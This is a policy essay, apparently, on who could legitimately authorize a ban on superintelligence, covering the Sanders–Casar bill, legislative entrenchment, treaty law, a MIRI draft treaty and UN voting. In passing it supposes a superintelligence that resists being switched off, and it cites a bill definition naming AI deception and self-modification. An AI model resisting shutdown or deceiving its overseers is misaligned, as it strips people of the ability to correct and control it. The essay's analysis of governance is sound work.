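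The patient has no right to a cure that endangers everyone else. But a ban would stop people who were trying to help her, which is more than declining to help. McCarthy allows proportionate force against people who wrongly impose risks on others. The police may stop an ambulance from driving through a crowded market, for example, but not from using an empty road. By the same reasoning, a government could stop a dangerous superintelligence project, but would have trouble justifying a ban that continued after researchers had found a safe method. McCarthy also says that governments must meet certain procedural constraints before they may punish people for imposing risks. So a government needs the authority to stop the builders even if they are in the wrong.

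### If both choices need authorization

Nobody could opt out of living in a world with superintelligence, or in a world that had banned it. Some people therefore think both choices need the same authorization, and neither side should have to justify itself more than the other. Leaving things as they are isn't neutral, because companies keep building while everyone else decides. Even a safe superintelligence might need a mandate, since it or its owners could have great power over people who had never agreed to it.

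This view seems right about the permanent choices, but it leaves open what should happen before anyone has authorized either one. Requiring everyone's consent wouldn't help, because the patient could veto the ban and her neighbour could veto building superintelligence, while the companies carried on. A temporary halt is a better default because it keeps both options open. Governments can lift it, but they may not be able to switch off a superintelligence that resists them. The same reasoning counts against a ban that nobody could repeal.

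### What developers have said about consent

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that people everywhere should "democratically decide" what limits and default settings AI systems have, but admitted that they didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this. They did not propose a vote on whether to build superintelligence. They favored building it because they believed it would lead to a much better world, and because they thought stopping it would be risky and difficult, requiring something like a global surveillance regime that might still fail. The second reason, if correct, is a serious objection to a ban, but it doesn't show that anyone gave OpenAI permission to build superintelligence.

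By 2026, developers were offering governments a larger role. In April, Altman wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that key decisions about AI should be made democratically and "not just made by AI labs". In June, Altman and Pachocki supported an international organization that could help the world slow the development of the most advanced AI in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They also planned to automate much of AI research, partly so that people could "collectively decide the path toward the future". Under that plan, the public would decide after much of the building was done. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), Anthropic suggested the same month that a slowdown might benefit the world if its global peers agreed and there was some way to enforce it.

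OpenAI went further in September, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety rules and for shared international standards on when development should slow or stop. He also wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement until it could be done safely. In October, Altman said that the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology", as Tangermann (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*. He was talking about AI in general, not extinction, but he was making the kind of trade-off that McCarthy describes, on behalf of people who might weigh it differently. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people, but called it "imperative" to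 keep building smarter AI.

Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses AI companies of talking about democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent. The accusation is fair about the decision to build, but less fair about regulation, since OpenAI has now asked for binding rules that could slow the company down.

### Acting first and asking afterwards

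Organizing a worldwide decision could take years, and a company might build superintelligence sooner than that. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Without a mandate, they could impose a provisional halt and seek authorization afterwards. McCarthy's drug example supports this, because you may take your neighbour's drug when there is no time to ask. But you still owe your neighbour compensation, and once they are home you should ask before taking any more.

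Developers could make a similar argument for building superintelligence before a less careful rival does. But a government can end a halt if the public rejects it, while a company may have no way to undo a superintelligence.

A provisional halt needs an expiry date, and someone other than the government that imposed it should decide whether to renew it. Under the UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, emergency regulations last at most 30 days, and they lapse sooner unless both Houses of Parliament approve them. South Africa's constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, by a simple majority the first time and by 60% after that. In the United States, presidents can renew national emergencies themselves, and they have kept one concerning Iran in force for more than 45 years.

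A halt on superintelligence would need longer than 30 days, perhaps a year or two, but each renewal could still require a larger majority than the last. The halt should also end at once if the people whose authorization the government seeks reject it, or if the government misses a deadline for asking them. Without that deadline, a government could prolong the halt by never holding the vote. The Sanders–Casar bill has a similar weakness. As Sanders and Casar summarize it, the bill's pause on advanced AI would last until a new federal regulator was running and had established clear rules, so a government could extend the pause by delaying the regulator.

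Expiry dates also carry a risk, because a company could prepare during the halt and resume work the day it lapsed. Legislators who still thought the danger was serious could vote to renew the halt before then, but they would have to persuade enough colleagues each time.

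## Enactment by national legislatures

An elected legislature can make a ban binding on everyone in its country, including people who voted against the legislators who passed it, because those people had an equal say and can help elect a new legislature to repeal the ban. This is the best-established way to authorize a ban. But the authority comes from one country's voters, who renew or withdraw it every few years, so it is hard to see how it could support a global or permanent ban.

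Legislatures also differ in what domestic laws they can pass. The UK Parliament can legislate on any subject, but the US Congress can legislate only on subjects the Constitution assigns to it. A US ban on superintelligence would probably rest on Congress's power to regulate commerce between the states and with other countries.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, is his co-sponsor in the House. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

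The bill (H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate) would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, with no end date. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system would count as superintelligent if it beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first part is narrower than in the summary that Sanders and Casar published with their announcement, and would no longer cover an AI that did office work only as well as a competent employee. Under the second part, a system that was useless at most tasks would still count if it could design and release a disease that killed everyone.

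Accounts of the bill differ on whether the ban goes further than this. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign. If Roll Call's account is right, the sponsors will find it harder to answer Schlangen's complaint in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), since today's models can deceive people.

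Besides the permanent ban, the bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 calculations. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to identify models that may pose systemic risks. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public release. The department would also monitor advanced systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

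Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, compares this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which would force them to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to the trade news site MeriTalk.

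Some of the bill's supporters gave reasons that don't require a permanent ban. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks the current path will most likely end in catastrophe, and he told the Associated Press that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". That is a good reason to pass a ban now, but not to make it permanent. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, drew this distinction when he opposed the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He accepts that a pause of several years may be necessary and wants an AI agency, but thinks a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far.

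The bill has not become law. Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to introduce a new bill. Democrats will control both chambers from that day, but President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

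A British bill also seeks to ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 8 September 2026). A UK ban would face fewer obstacles than an American one if the government wanted it. A simple majority in each House of Parliament is enough, and the Commons can usually override the Lords after about a year. But the government controls most of the Commons timetable, so a bill it opposes has little chance of passing.

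### What "permanent" means in a statute

Neither legislature could make an ordinary law permanent in the everyday sense. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist, stated the British rule against binding later Parliaments in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, and A. V. Dicey gave the standard explanation in 1885. If Parliament has unlimited power to make law, each new Parliament must have it too, and a Parliament that could bind its successors would limit that power.

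One of Dicey's examples was the union of England and Scotland in 1707. Its terms required professors at Scottish universities to subscribe to the Church of Scotland's confession of faith "in all time coming". Parliament dropped the requirement for most of them in 1853.

Parliament could bypass a two-thirds rule in a British superintelligence ban by passing an ordinary bill, as it did with a similar rule in 2019. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 generally required two thirds of MPs to agree before the Commons could call an early election. In the autumn of 2019, Boris Johnson's government asked for one three times and fell short each time. It then introduced a short bill that set a date for the election and needed only a simple majority. The bill passed, and the country voted that December.

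American courts have long accepted a similar rule. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the Supreme Court said that one legislature cannot reduce the powers of the next, though it also held that Georgia could not take back land it had already granted. When Congress calls a law permanent, it means only that the law has no expiry date. In 1998, for example, Congress passed a three-year ban on state and local taxes on internet access. It extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. Congress can still repeal the ban but no longer has to renew it.

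If a ban had to be renewed every three years, its supporters would need to win a vote in both chambers of Congress each time, and usually the president's signature too. If it had no expiry date, its opponents would have to do the same to end it. Because Congress struggles to pass controversial laws, a "permanent" ban could easily survive for decades after most Americans had stopped supporting it. It could also be repealed within a year of enactment if one election went badly for its sponsors.

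The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule challenged the rule against binding successors in *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002). Entrenchment makes a law harder to repeal than it was to pass, as when a simple majority passes a law that only a two-thirds majority can repeal. Posner and Vermeule argued that nothing in the US Constitution forbids this. Blackstone's rule grew out of the sovereignty of Parliament, and Congress has never been sovereign in that way. They also pointed out that legislatures already bind their successors by other means, such as contracts and debts, and argued that entrenchment is just another policy tool that can be used well or badly.

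Their argument has some force for superintelligence. A company that expected the next Congress to repeal a ban might keep its researchers together, go on buying chips and wait. If it expected the ban to last, it would be more likely to invest in something else.

John Roberts (a law professor, not the Chief Justice) and Erwin Chemerinsky replied in 2003 that the Constitution gives every Congress the same legislative power, and that entrenchment would let a temporary majority keep governing after voters had removed it. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport objected the same year that the Constitution's provisions are hard to repeal but also had to win broad support before they took effect. They argued that a law that takes 51% of legislators to pass but 67% to repeal has not met that standard.

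These replies seem stronger than the comparison with debt. A later Congress that inherits a debt has less money but can still decide how to use the rest, whereas one that inherits an entrenched ban cannot decide a question that its voters may have elected it to reopen. Entrenchment is also hard to secure. Unless the two-thirds rule covers its own repeal, a simple majority can repeal the rule and then the ban. If the rule does cover its own repeal, a court would have to enforce it by striking down a later Act of Congress on the authority of an earlier one.

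### What a constitutional amendment would add

Americans can bind later Congresses by amending the Constitution. Under Article V, two thirds of each chamber can propose an amendment, or two thirds of the state legislatures can require Congress to call a convention to propose one. Three quarters of the states, now 38 of 50, must then ratify it. Congress could not repeal a ban adopted this way, and the courts could strike down any law that conflicted with it.

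An amendment would answer McGinnis and Rappaport's objection, because it would be as hard to adopt as to repeal. But any 13 states could block a repeal, and the 13 least populous states had only 14.6 million people between them in the 2020 census, or 4.4% of Americans. If researchers found a safe way to build superintelligence, the ban could remain in force even if the other 95.6% wanted it lifted.

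Even so, a constitutional amendment isn't permanent. The Eighteenth Amendment banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks in the United States from January 1920, and the Twenty-first Amendment repealed it in December 1933. Both amendments met the Article V thresholds, less than fifteen years apart.

### Whether an election can supply the mandate

Politicians who win an election often say that the voters have given them a mandate for their policies. In *Myth of the Presidential Mandate* (1990), Robert Dahl objected that vote totals show who won but not why. On election night in 1980, Ronald Reagan's running mate, George H. W. Bush, claimed a mandate for peace, freedom, prosperity and more. Reagan had won only about 51% of the vote, and many of his voters mainly wanted to be rid of Jimmy Carter. Before opinion surveys existed, presidents had even less evidence of why people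 had voted for them.

Suppose 60 of 100 voters choose a party that promises to ban superintelligence and to cut the cost of health care. Only 25 of them want the ban, and the other 35 oppose it but care more about health care. The 40 people who vote for the other party also oppose the ban. The winning party has a majority and can truthfully say it campaigned on the ban, even though 75 of the 100 voters oppose it.

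Something like this could easily have happened in the November 2026 midterms, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress by wide margins. Before the election, Casar promoted a set of AI proposals that included the superintelligence ban and a tax on AI to fund a jobs programme for laid-off workers, according to Semafor's *Progressive lawmakers prepare AI regulation push*. A voter who liked Casar's approach to AI might have been thinking only of the jobs programme. The bill's text was also less than six weeks old on election day, so few voters can have known what it would forbid.

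Analysts disagreed about how much AI had mattered in the 2026 midterms. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), described it as a newly prominent issue on which candidates of both parties had campaigned, and expected it to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Even if WilmerHale is closer to the truth, the campaign issues it describes were job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, and a candidate could promise action on all of them without taking a position on superintelligence. Only about a third of the Senate was up for election, so most senators who would vote on a ban in 2027 won their seats in 2022 or 2024.

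British parties make more detailed promises, and by convention the House of Lords does not block a bill that the governing party promised in its manifesto. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, but not a ban on superintelligence. Labour won 63% of the seats in that election with 34% of the votes, so even a clear promise of a ban would have had the support of only about a third of voters.

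Congress or Parliament would still have the authority to pass a ban. Voters elect representatives partly to deal with questions that nobody raised during the campaign, and a legislature that could act only on specific promises could not respond to an emergency. Voters who dislike a law can elect new representatives to repeal it. But this defence works only for laws that a later legislature can repeal. Sponsors who claimed that the American people had decided to give up superintelligence forever would need direct evidence of that decision, which no congressional election provides.

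### How few people could be behind a ban

The United States has about 340 million of the world's 8.3 billion people, or 4%. About 245 million of them, or 3% of humanity, are eligible to vote. If half of those vote, as in the 2018 midterms, 1.5% of humanity chooses the House of Representatives, and less than 1% may be enough to choose its majority. India has the world's largest electorate, but its roughly 970 million registered voters in 2024 were only about 12% of humanity.

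The Senate could act with the support of far fewer people, because every state has two senators whatever its size. The table uses the 2020 census and assumes that all 100 senators vote and that both senators from a state vote the same way.

| What the votes would achieve | Least populous states needed | Their share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill with 50 votes and the vice president's casting vote | 25 | 16% |
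| Pass a bill without the vice president | 26 | 18% |
| End a filibuster with 60 votes | 30 | 24% |

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the practice of blocking a bill by refusing to end debate on it. In the most extreme case, senators from states with about a quarter of the US population could get a ban through the Senate. The House would also have to pass it, and because House districts have roughly equal populations, representatives of about half the country would have to agree.

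Real coalitions don't divide so neatly by the size of states, and a ban that passed would probably have much wider support than these minimums. Still, the figures show that a Senate majority is poor evidence of majority support even among Americans. The 4% figure is a serious objection if Congress claims to be deciding for the other 96% of the world's people, but not if the ban applies only in the United States, since Americans are entitled to decide what companies may do in their own country.

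### What a national law can do abroad

A US ban could stop much of the world's most advanced AI development even without foreign cooperation, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies. Congress could also forbid US citizens to work on superintelligence in other countries.

Congress could even make it a crime for foreigners to build superintelligence in their own countries, but the United States would struggle to enforce the law. A state may not send its police into another country without that country's consent. It can ask for a suspect's extradition, but most extradition treaties apply only to conduct that both countries treat as a crime. A researcher in a country without a ban would therefore be fairly safe at home and might risk arrest only when travelling.

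Export controls are more practical, and the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders lists them among the policies that the bill would use to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world". They deny foreign developers the equipment they need. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Some of its rules also cover chips that foreign companies make with American technology, so a Taiwanese manufacturer may need a US licence to supply a Chinese customer.

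An ordinary export control is fairly easy to justify to foreigners, because they have no general right to buy American chips. The rule for the Taiwanese manufacturer is harder to justify, because it lets Congress control a sale between two foreign companies that had no say in the law. Under the all-subjected principle, at least the manufacturer would be entitled to a say. Export controls also leave it legal to train powerful systems, so a country that makes its own chips, or finds a way to train such systems with fewer chips, can continue.

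The bill therefore also makes it US policy to seek international agreements, and Roll Call reports that the new department would have to work with the State Department to pursue them. Sanders compared the task to nuclear arms control, telling the Associated Press that Reagan had negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. But Congress can't negotiate a treaty itself, and presidents of both parties have treated its instructions about diplomacy as advice. In the week Sanders introduced the bill, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. He would be unlikely to pursue a worldwide ban energetically, even if the law required it.

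Some critics of the bill, including people in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home until there is an international agreement. They presumably worry, as Castro did for ITIF, that foreign developers would not stop. Casar replied that no other industry is allowed to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulating American companies, but it doesn't address the worry about foreign ones.

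When he announced the bill, Sanders said that the American people and "people throughout the world must determine that future". Americans would have a say through Congress, but people in other countries would have one only if their governments joined the agreement that American diplomats were supposed to seek.

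## Agreement between states by treaty

Congress can forbid Americans to build superintelligence, but people in other countries have given it no authority over them. A treaty binds only the states that agree to it, a principle called state consent. Each state agrees on behalf of its own people, so if every state joined a ban, no country could complain that foreigners had imposed it. But a government can agree to a treaty that its people oppose or were never asked about.

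### From negotiation to domestic law

If 150 governments met to negotiate a ban on superintelligence, their unelected diplomats would first have to settle the wording. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), an international conference adopts a treaty's text by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. If all 150 voted, 100 could settle the definition of superintelligence over the objections of the other 50. Those 50 would not have to join the treaty, because adopting a text does not bind any state to it.

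A head of government or foreign minister can then sign the treaty. If the treaty requires ratification, a country that has only signed does not yet have to obey the ban, but it must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It agrees to be bound when it ratifies. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that a government can use the time between signing and ratifying to seek approval at home and pass any laws it needs.

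A treaty with many parties usually takes effect once a set number of states have ratified it, and negotiators can require particular states to be among them. That requirement makes the treaty more useful if it takes effect, but lets any of those states block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states, and it is still not in force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

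If citizens have a say in a treaty, it is usually through the legislature that approves ratification. In the United States, approval requires two thirds of the senators present. *International Law in National Legal Systems*, which draws on data from 101 countries between 1815 and 2013, finds that states have steadily widened the range of treaties that need a legislature's approval first. In many countries, judges can also check a treaty against the constitution before ratification, according to *Separation of Powers, Treaty-Making, and Treaty Withdrawal*. But a legislature usually has to accept or reject the text that governments negotiated. Members who wanted to ban superintelligence only until it was safe could not make a permanent ban conditional without reopening talks with every other country.

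Swiss citizens have more power over treaties than citizens of most countries. Important agreements need Parliament's approval and are also subject to a referendum, according to ch.ch's government guide *Switzerland and international law*. A vote is compulsory before Switzerland joins a collective security organization or a supranational community (Swiss Federal Chancellery, *mandatory referendum*). For other important treaties, 50,000 voters or eight cantons can demand a vote within 100 days (International IDEA, *Issues in relation to which referendums are optional at the national level*). In 1992, Swiss voters rejected joining the European Economic Area by 50.3% to 49.7%. A treaty banning superintelligence would need new criminal laws, so opponents could probably force a vote on it. The result would be good evidence of what Swiss voters wanted, but a global ban would apply to everyone, and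 Switzerland has only 9 million people.

Some countries treat a ratified treaty as part of their own law. In others, including the United Kingdom, the legislature must pass a law before the treaty can change anyone's legal rights. If the British government ratified a ban but Parliament refused to pass that law, British researchers could lawfully continue developing superintelligence, and the country would be in breach of the treaty. The government could not use Parliament's refusal as an excuse, because the Vienna Convention forbids a state to cite its own law to justify breaching a treaty.

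### A draft treaty on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a full draft treaty. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from AI, published it in November 2025. The treaty would ban training any new AI system with more than 10^24 calculations, a tenth of the level at which the Sanders–Casar pause begins. Anyone who owned a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Governments would also forbid research that made AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and his colleagues set these limits well short of superintelligence because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

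The United States and China would lead the treaty effort. In one scenario Scher and colleagues sketch, the two countries issue a joint declaration, exchange confidential information about their most powerful systems, test ways of checking each other's chips, and then conclude a formal treaty. Other states could join for security and access to AI infrastructure, and members could put sanctions on reluctant ones. Scher and colleagues want every country to join because they think a halt in the United States alone might gain only six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a halt in both countries might gain a couple of years before somebody else did.

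The draft treaty has unlimited duration, although the title refers to "premature" superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say they intend it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. In their commentary, they suggest possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a research field with many years of success in making AI systems do what people intend, and a single AI project under global monitoring. But the treaty's articles on revision and duration don't mention these conditions, so a member that thought they had been met would have no legal right to have the ban lifted.

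Under the draft treaty, an Executive Council would make that decision, and its only members at first would be the United States and China. The Council could amend the treaty by consensus, without a vote of the other members. Those members could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council could ignore them. Under the Vienna Convention, an amendment ordinarily doesn't bind a member that hasn't accepted it, but the draft would let the United States and China tighten the rules for Brazil without Brazil's agreement. Either of them could also block any relaxation that the rest of the world wanted.

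Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse the treaty for authoritarian purposes, since it would require officials to track researchers and would concentrate AI chips in places that officials control. They think the current course is more dangerous, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. As safeguards, they suggest narrow legal powers, shared control among several countries, and transparency.

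Their comparison assumes that somebody could control a superintelligence, and they doubt that AI companies are on course to do so. If they are right, the current course is more likely to end in extinction than in dictatorship. The risk of extinction would still be a reason for a treaty, but it would not make the treaty's surveillance any safer. Shared control would also do little to protect Chinese dissidents if the Chinese government were one of the two sharing it.

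### Governments that do not represent their people

Under the Vienna Convention, a president, prime minister or foreign minister can act for a state without showing proof of authority, whether or not the state's government was elected. In China, a committee of the national legislature ratifies important treaties, but voters directly elect only the lowest levels of local congress. Even some democracies give voters little say. India's government can ratify a treaty without a vote in Parliament, although it needs Parliament's approval to change domestic law.

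The V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy worldwide, estimated that 72% of people lived under autocratic governments in 2024. By that estimate, if every government ratified a ban, fewer than three in ten people would have been able to choose the government that consented for them.

Buchanan and Keohane accepted this objection in their 2006 article, arguing that a state's consent does little to make an international institution legitimate if its government isn't democratic or systematically violates human rights. They thought global democracy was unfeasible for the time being, so rather than wait for it, they proposed that an institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states. It must also not persist in violating basic human rights, must bring benefits that people could not otherwise get, and must live up to its own procedures and goals. Finally, it must be open enough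 for outsiders to check all this and press for changes.

A ban could meet much of Buchanan and Keohane's standard. If it prevented extinction, it would easily pass the test of benefits. The draft treaty does worse on openness, since its reports on researchers would go to the Executive Council and much of the other evidence would stay confidential. It would also start with the consent of only one democracy. Publishing more and giving other democracies seats on the Council could fix these problems. Even then, meeting the standard would show only that the institution had a right to govern. It would give people in autocracies a reason to respect the ban, but it would not mean that they had authorized it.

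### States that stay outside

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a commentary on the matching article of a later convention, calls this a fundamental principle and reports that the drafters argued mainly about its consequences and exceptions. A state outside the treaty can accept an obligation in writing. A treaty rule can also come to bind outside states as custom if states generally follow it and regard it as law. That usually takes years, and a state that has objected from the start is generally exempt.

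The draft treaty would still severely affect states that did not join. Members would deny them AI chips and chipmaking equipment. If members had credible evidence that an outside state was trying to build superintelligence, they could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, they would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They could not annex territory or use the danger as a pretext for changing a government.

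Members could defend refusing to sell chips as an ordinary export control, but using force against an outsider would be harder to justify. Members would promise not to treat one another's Protective Actions as aggression, but an outsider would have made no such promise, and the UN Charter protects it from attack. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51, which refers to an armed attack. Many lawyers think a state may also strike first when an attack is imminent, but a data centre that might produce a superintelligence in two years would be a difficult case.

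*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a government that understood the danger would want to join a ban, since even North Korea's leaders don't seek their own destruction. It accepts military force, or even war, as a last resort against a government that kept developing superintelligence. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, mentions only export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation.

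Countries would not need a treaty to justify stopping a neighbour's project that was about to kill everyone, but the draft would also apply to much less dangerous projects. It presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, took about four times the permitted amount of training. A country outside the treaty that trained a similar model could therefore become a target, although DeepSeek-R1 has not threatened human survival. Action would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but the Executive Council would judge that, and because it would decide by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

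Christiano offers a better reason for putting pressure on outsiders. He thinks states have a duty to help solve problems that threaten everyone, so they can't refuse a fair agreement for any reason they like. A government that rejected a ban because it wanted to dominate its neighbours would have no good claim to be left alone, but one that objected to never getting a vote on lifting the ban would have a much better claim. Under the all-subjected principle, its people would be entitled to that vote once member states started using force against them.

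### Two governments deciding for everyone

Under the draft treaty, the governments of the United States and China could decide for everyone else who may build advanced AI, and when, but the two countries have about 1.75 billion of the world's 8.3 billion people, or 21%. If only people with a competitively elected national government count, that share falls to 4%, all of them in the United States.

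Some people already fear that the first countries to develop superintelligence will stop others from following, much as the first nuclear powers wrote rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. Other countries might receive some money and technology for cooperating, but they could never catch up. A ban that Washington and Beijing both obeyed would keep them from gaining this advantage while it lasted, but the danger would return when they lifted it. If they controlled the Executive Council, they could choose the location, staff and owners of the single project that went ahead.

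The United States and China would also be harder to inspect than any other country. The draft lets any member request an inspection of a suspicious site, but the whole Council must approve it, so each of the two could veto an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on practical grounds: no agreement could work without both countries, and a small Council could act quickly. They also leave room for more members. Their argument explains why the two countries need a veto over whether they join, since nobody could force them to, but not why Nigeria should have no vote on an amendment that binds Nigerians.

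Christiano would judge the treaty partly by how governments negotiated it. In *Democratic Legitimacy and International Institutions* (2010), he prefers agreements among states to a world parliament, because peoples have very unequal stakes in global decisions and there are no worldwide parties or media to organize debate. But he wants the states to represent their citizens and to bargain fairly, which means a rich country should not exploit a poor one's greater need for a deal. Under international law, however, a treaty is void if a state's consent was obtained by unlawful force, but not normally if it was obtained by economic pressure. If Kenya signed the ban only because its hospitals would otherwise lose access to AI chips, its signature would be valid, though Christiano could reasonably call the bargain unfair.

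Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if a coalition of democracies builds advanced AI, countries outside it should receive major benefits and credible promises that nobody will violate their sovereignty. It favours such a coalition over a global democracy, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power. Although the paper concerns an international project to build advanced AI, the sponsors of a ban could also offer benefits by sharing safe medical AI with every country. They could not sincerely promise to respect other countries' sovereignty if they planned to bomb data centres.

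### Votes at the United Nations

A ban could have wider backing if its sponsors went through the United Nations General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote. Important questions need two thirds of the members present and voting, which is 129 if everyone votes. But the 129 least populous members, which could pass a proposal on their own, have only about 720 million people, or just under 9% of humanity. An even smaller share could block one, since the 65 least populous members, with about 1% of the world's people, could defeat a proposal that the other 128 supported.

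Forethought calls giving each state one vote arbitrary and very undemocratic. It estimates that around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. On current populations, the number is closer to 60. A citizen of Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, would have more than 100,000 times the voting power of a citizen of India. Weighting votes by population would correct this, but it would give China's government about a sixth of the total.

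The UN General Assembly could not impose a ban, because its resolutions on such matters are recommendations. It could adopt the text of a treaty and invite states to sign, but each state would decide whether to ratify it.

The Security Council can bind every member of the UN, including those that voted against a measure and those that had no vote. In April 2004, its 15 members unanimously passed Resolution 1540, which requires all states to ban terrorists and other non-state groups from making or possessing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution has no end date. India, which was not on the Council, objected that the Council was taking on the functions of a legislature. A similar resolution could require every country to forbid companies to build superintelligence, which would almost completely solve the problem of states that refuse to join a treaty. It would have to go further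 than Resolution 1540, though, because governments might build superintelligence themselves.

A Security Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. The table compares the governments that could make each decision. Its Security Council figure is based on votes in favour from all five permanent members and four of the smallest elected members, although a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution.

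| Route | Governments in favour | Their share of the world's people | Whom the decision binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the United States and China | 2 | 21% | The two countries |
| General Assembly resolution | 129 | 9% | Nobody |
| Security Council resolution | 9 | 25% | All 193 UN members |

The UN Security Council's power to bind every state doesn't come from wide representation. India, the world's most populous country, has no permanent seat. The veto would be especially important for a permanent ban, because ending the ban would require a new resolution, which any of the five permanent members could block. For now, the United States would probably veto the ban itself, because President Trump opposes global control of AI.

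### Ozone and human cloning

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best evidence that every government can agree to restrict a technology. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Only 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed it on the first day. It took effect in 1989, and by 2009 every UN member had ratified it. It now has 198 parties, including the European Union.

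The Protocol also used trade to put pressure on countries that had not joined. Members stopped buying the controlled chemicals from them, except from those that could show they were keeping to the limits anyway. In 1990, members agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for meeting the limits. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Members can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The tighter limits then bind all members, including those that voted against them.

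The sponsors of a superintelligence ban could copy the Montreal Protocol's arrangements. The fund and the double majority would make bargaining fairer than under the draft treaty, because poorer countries would receive help and could block changes that suited only the rich. But a country that expected superintelligence to cure diseases or win wars would be much harder to persuade, because it would have no substitute, whereas companies could replace most ozone-destroying chemicals with something that did much the same job.

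Governments had less success with human cloning. In 2001, France and Germany proposed that the UN negotiate a treaty against cloning to produce babies, a practice hardly any government defended. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to ban cloning embryos for medical research as well. Britain, China and others refused. In November 2003, a General Assembly committee voted by 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the decision.

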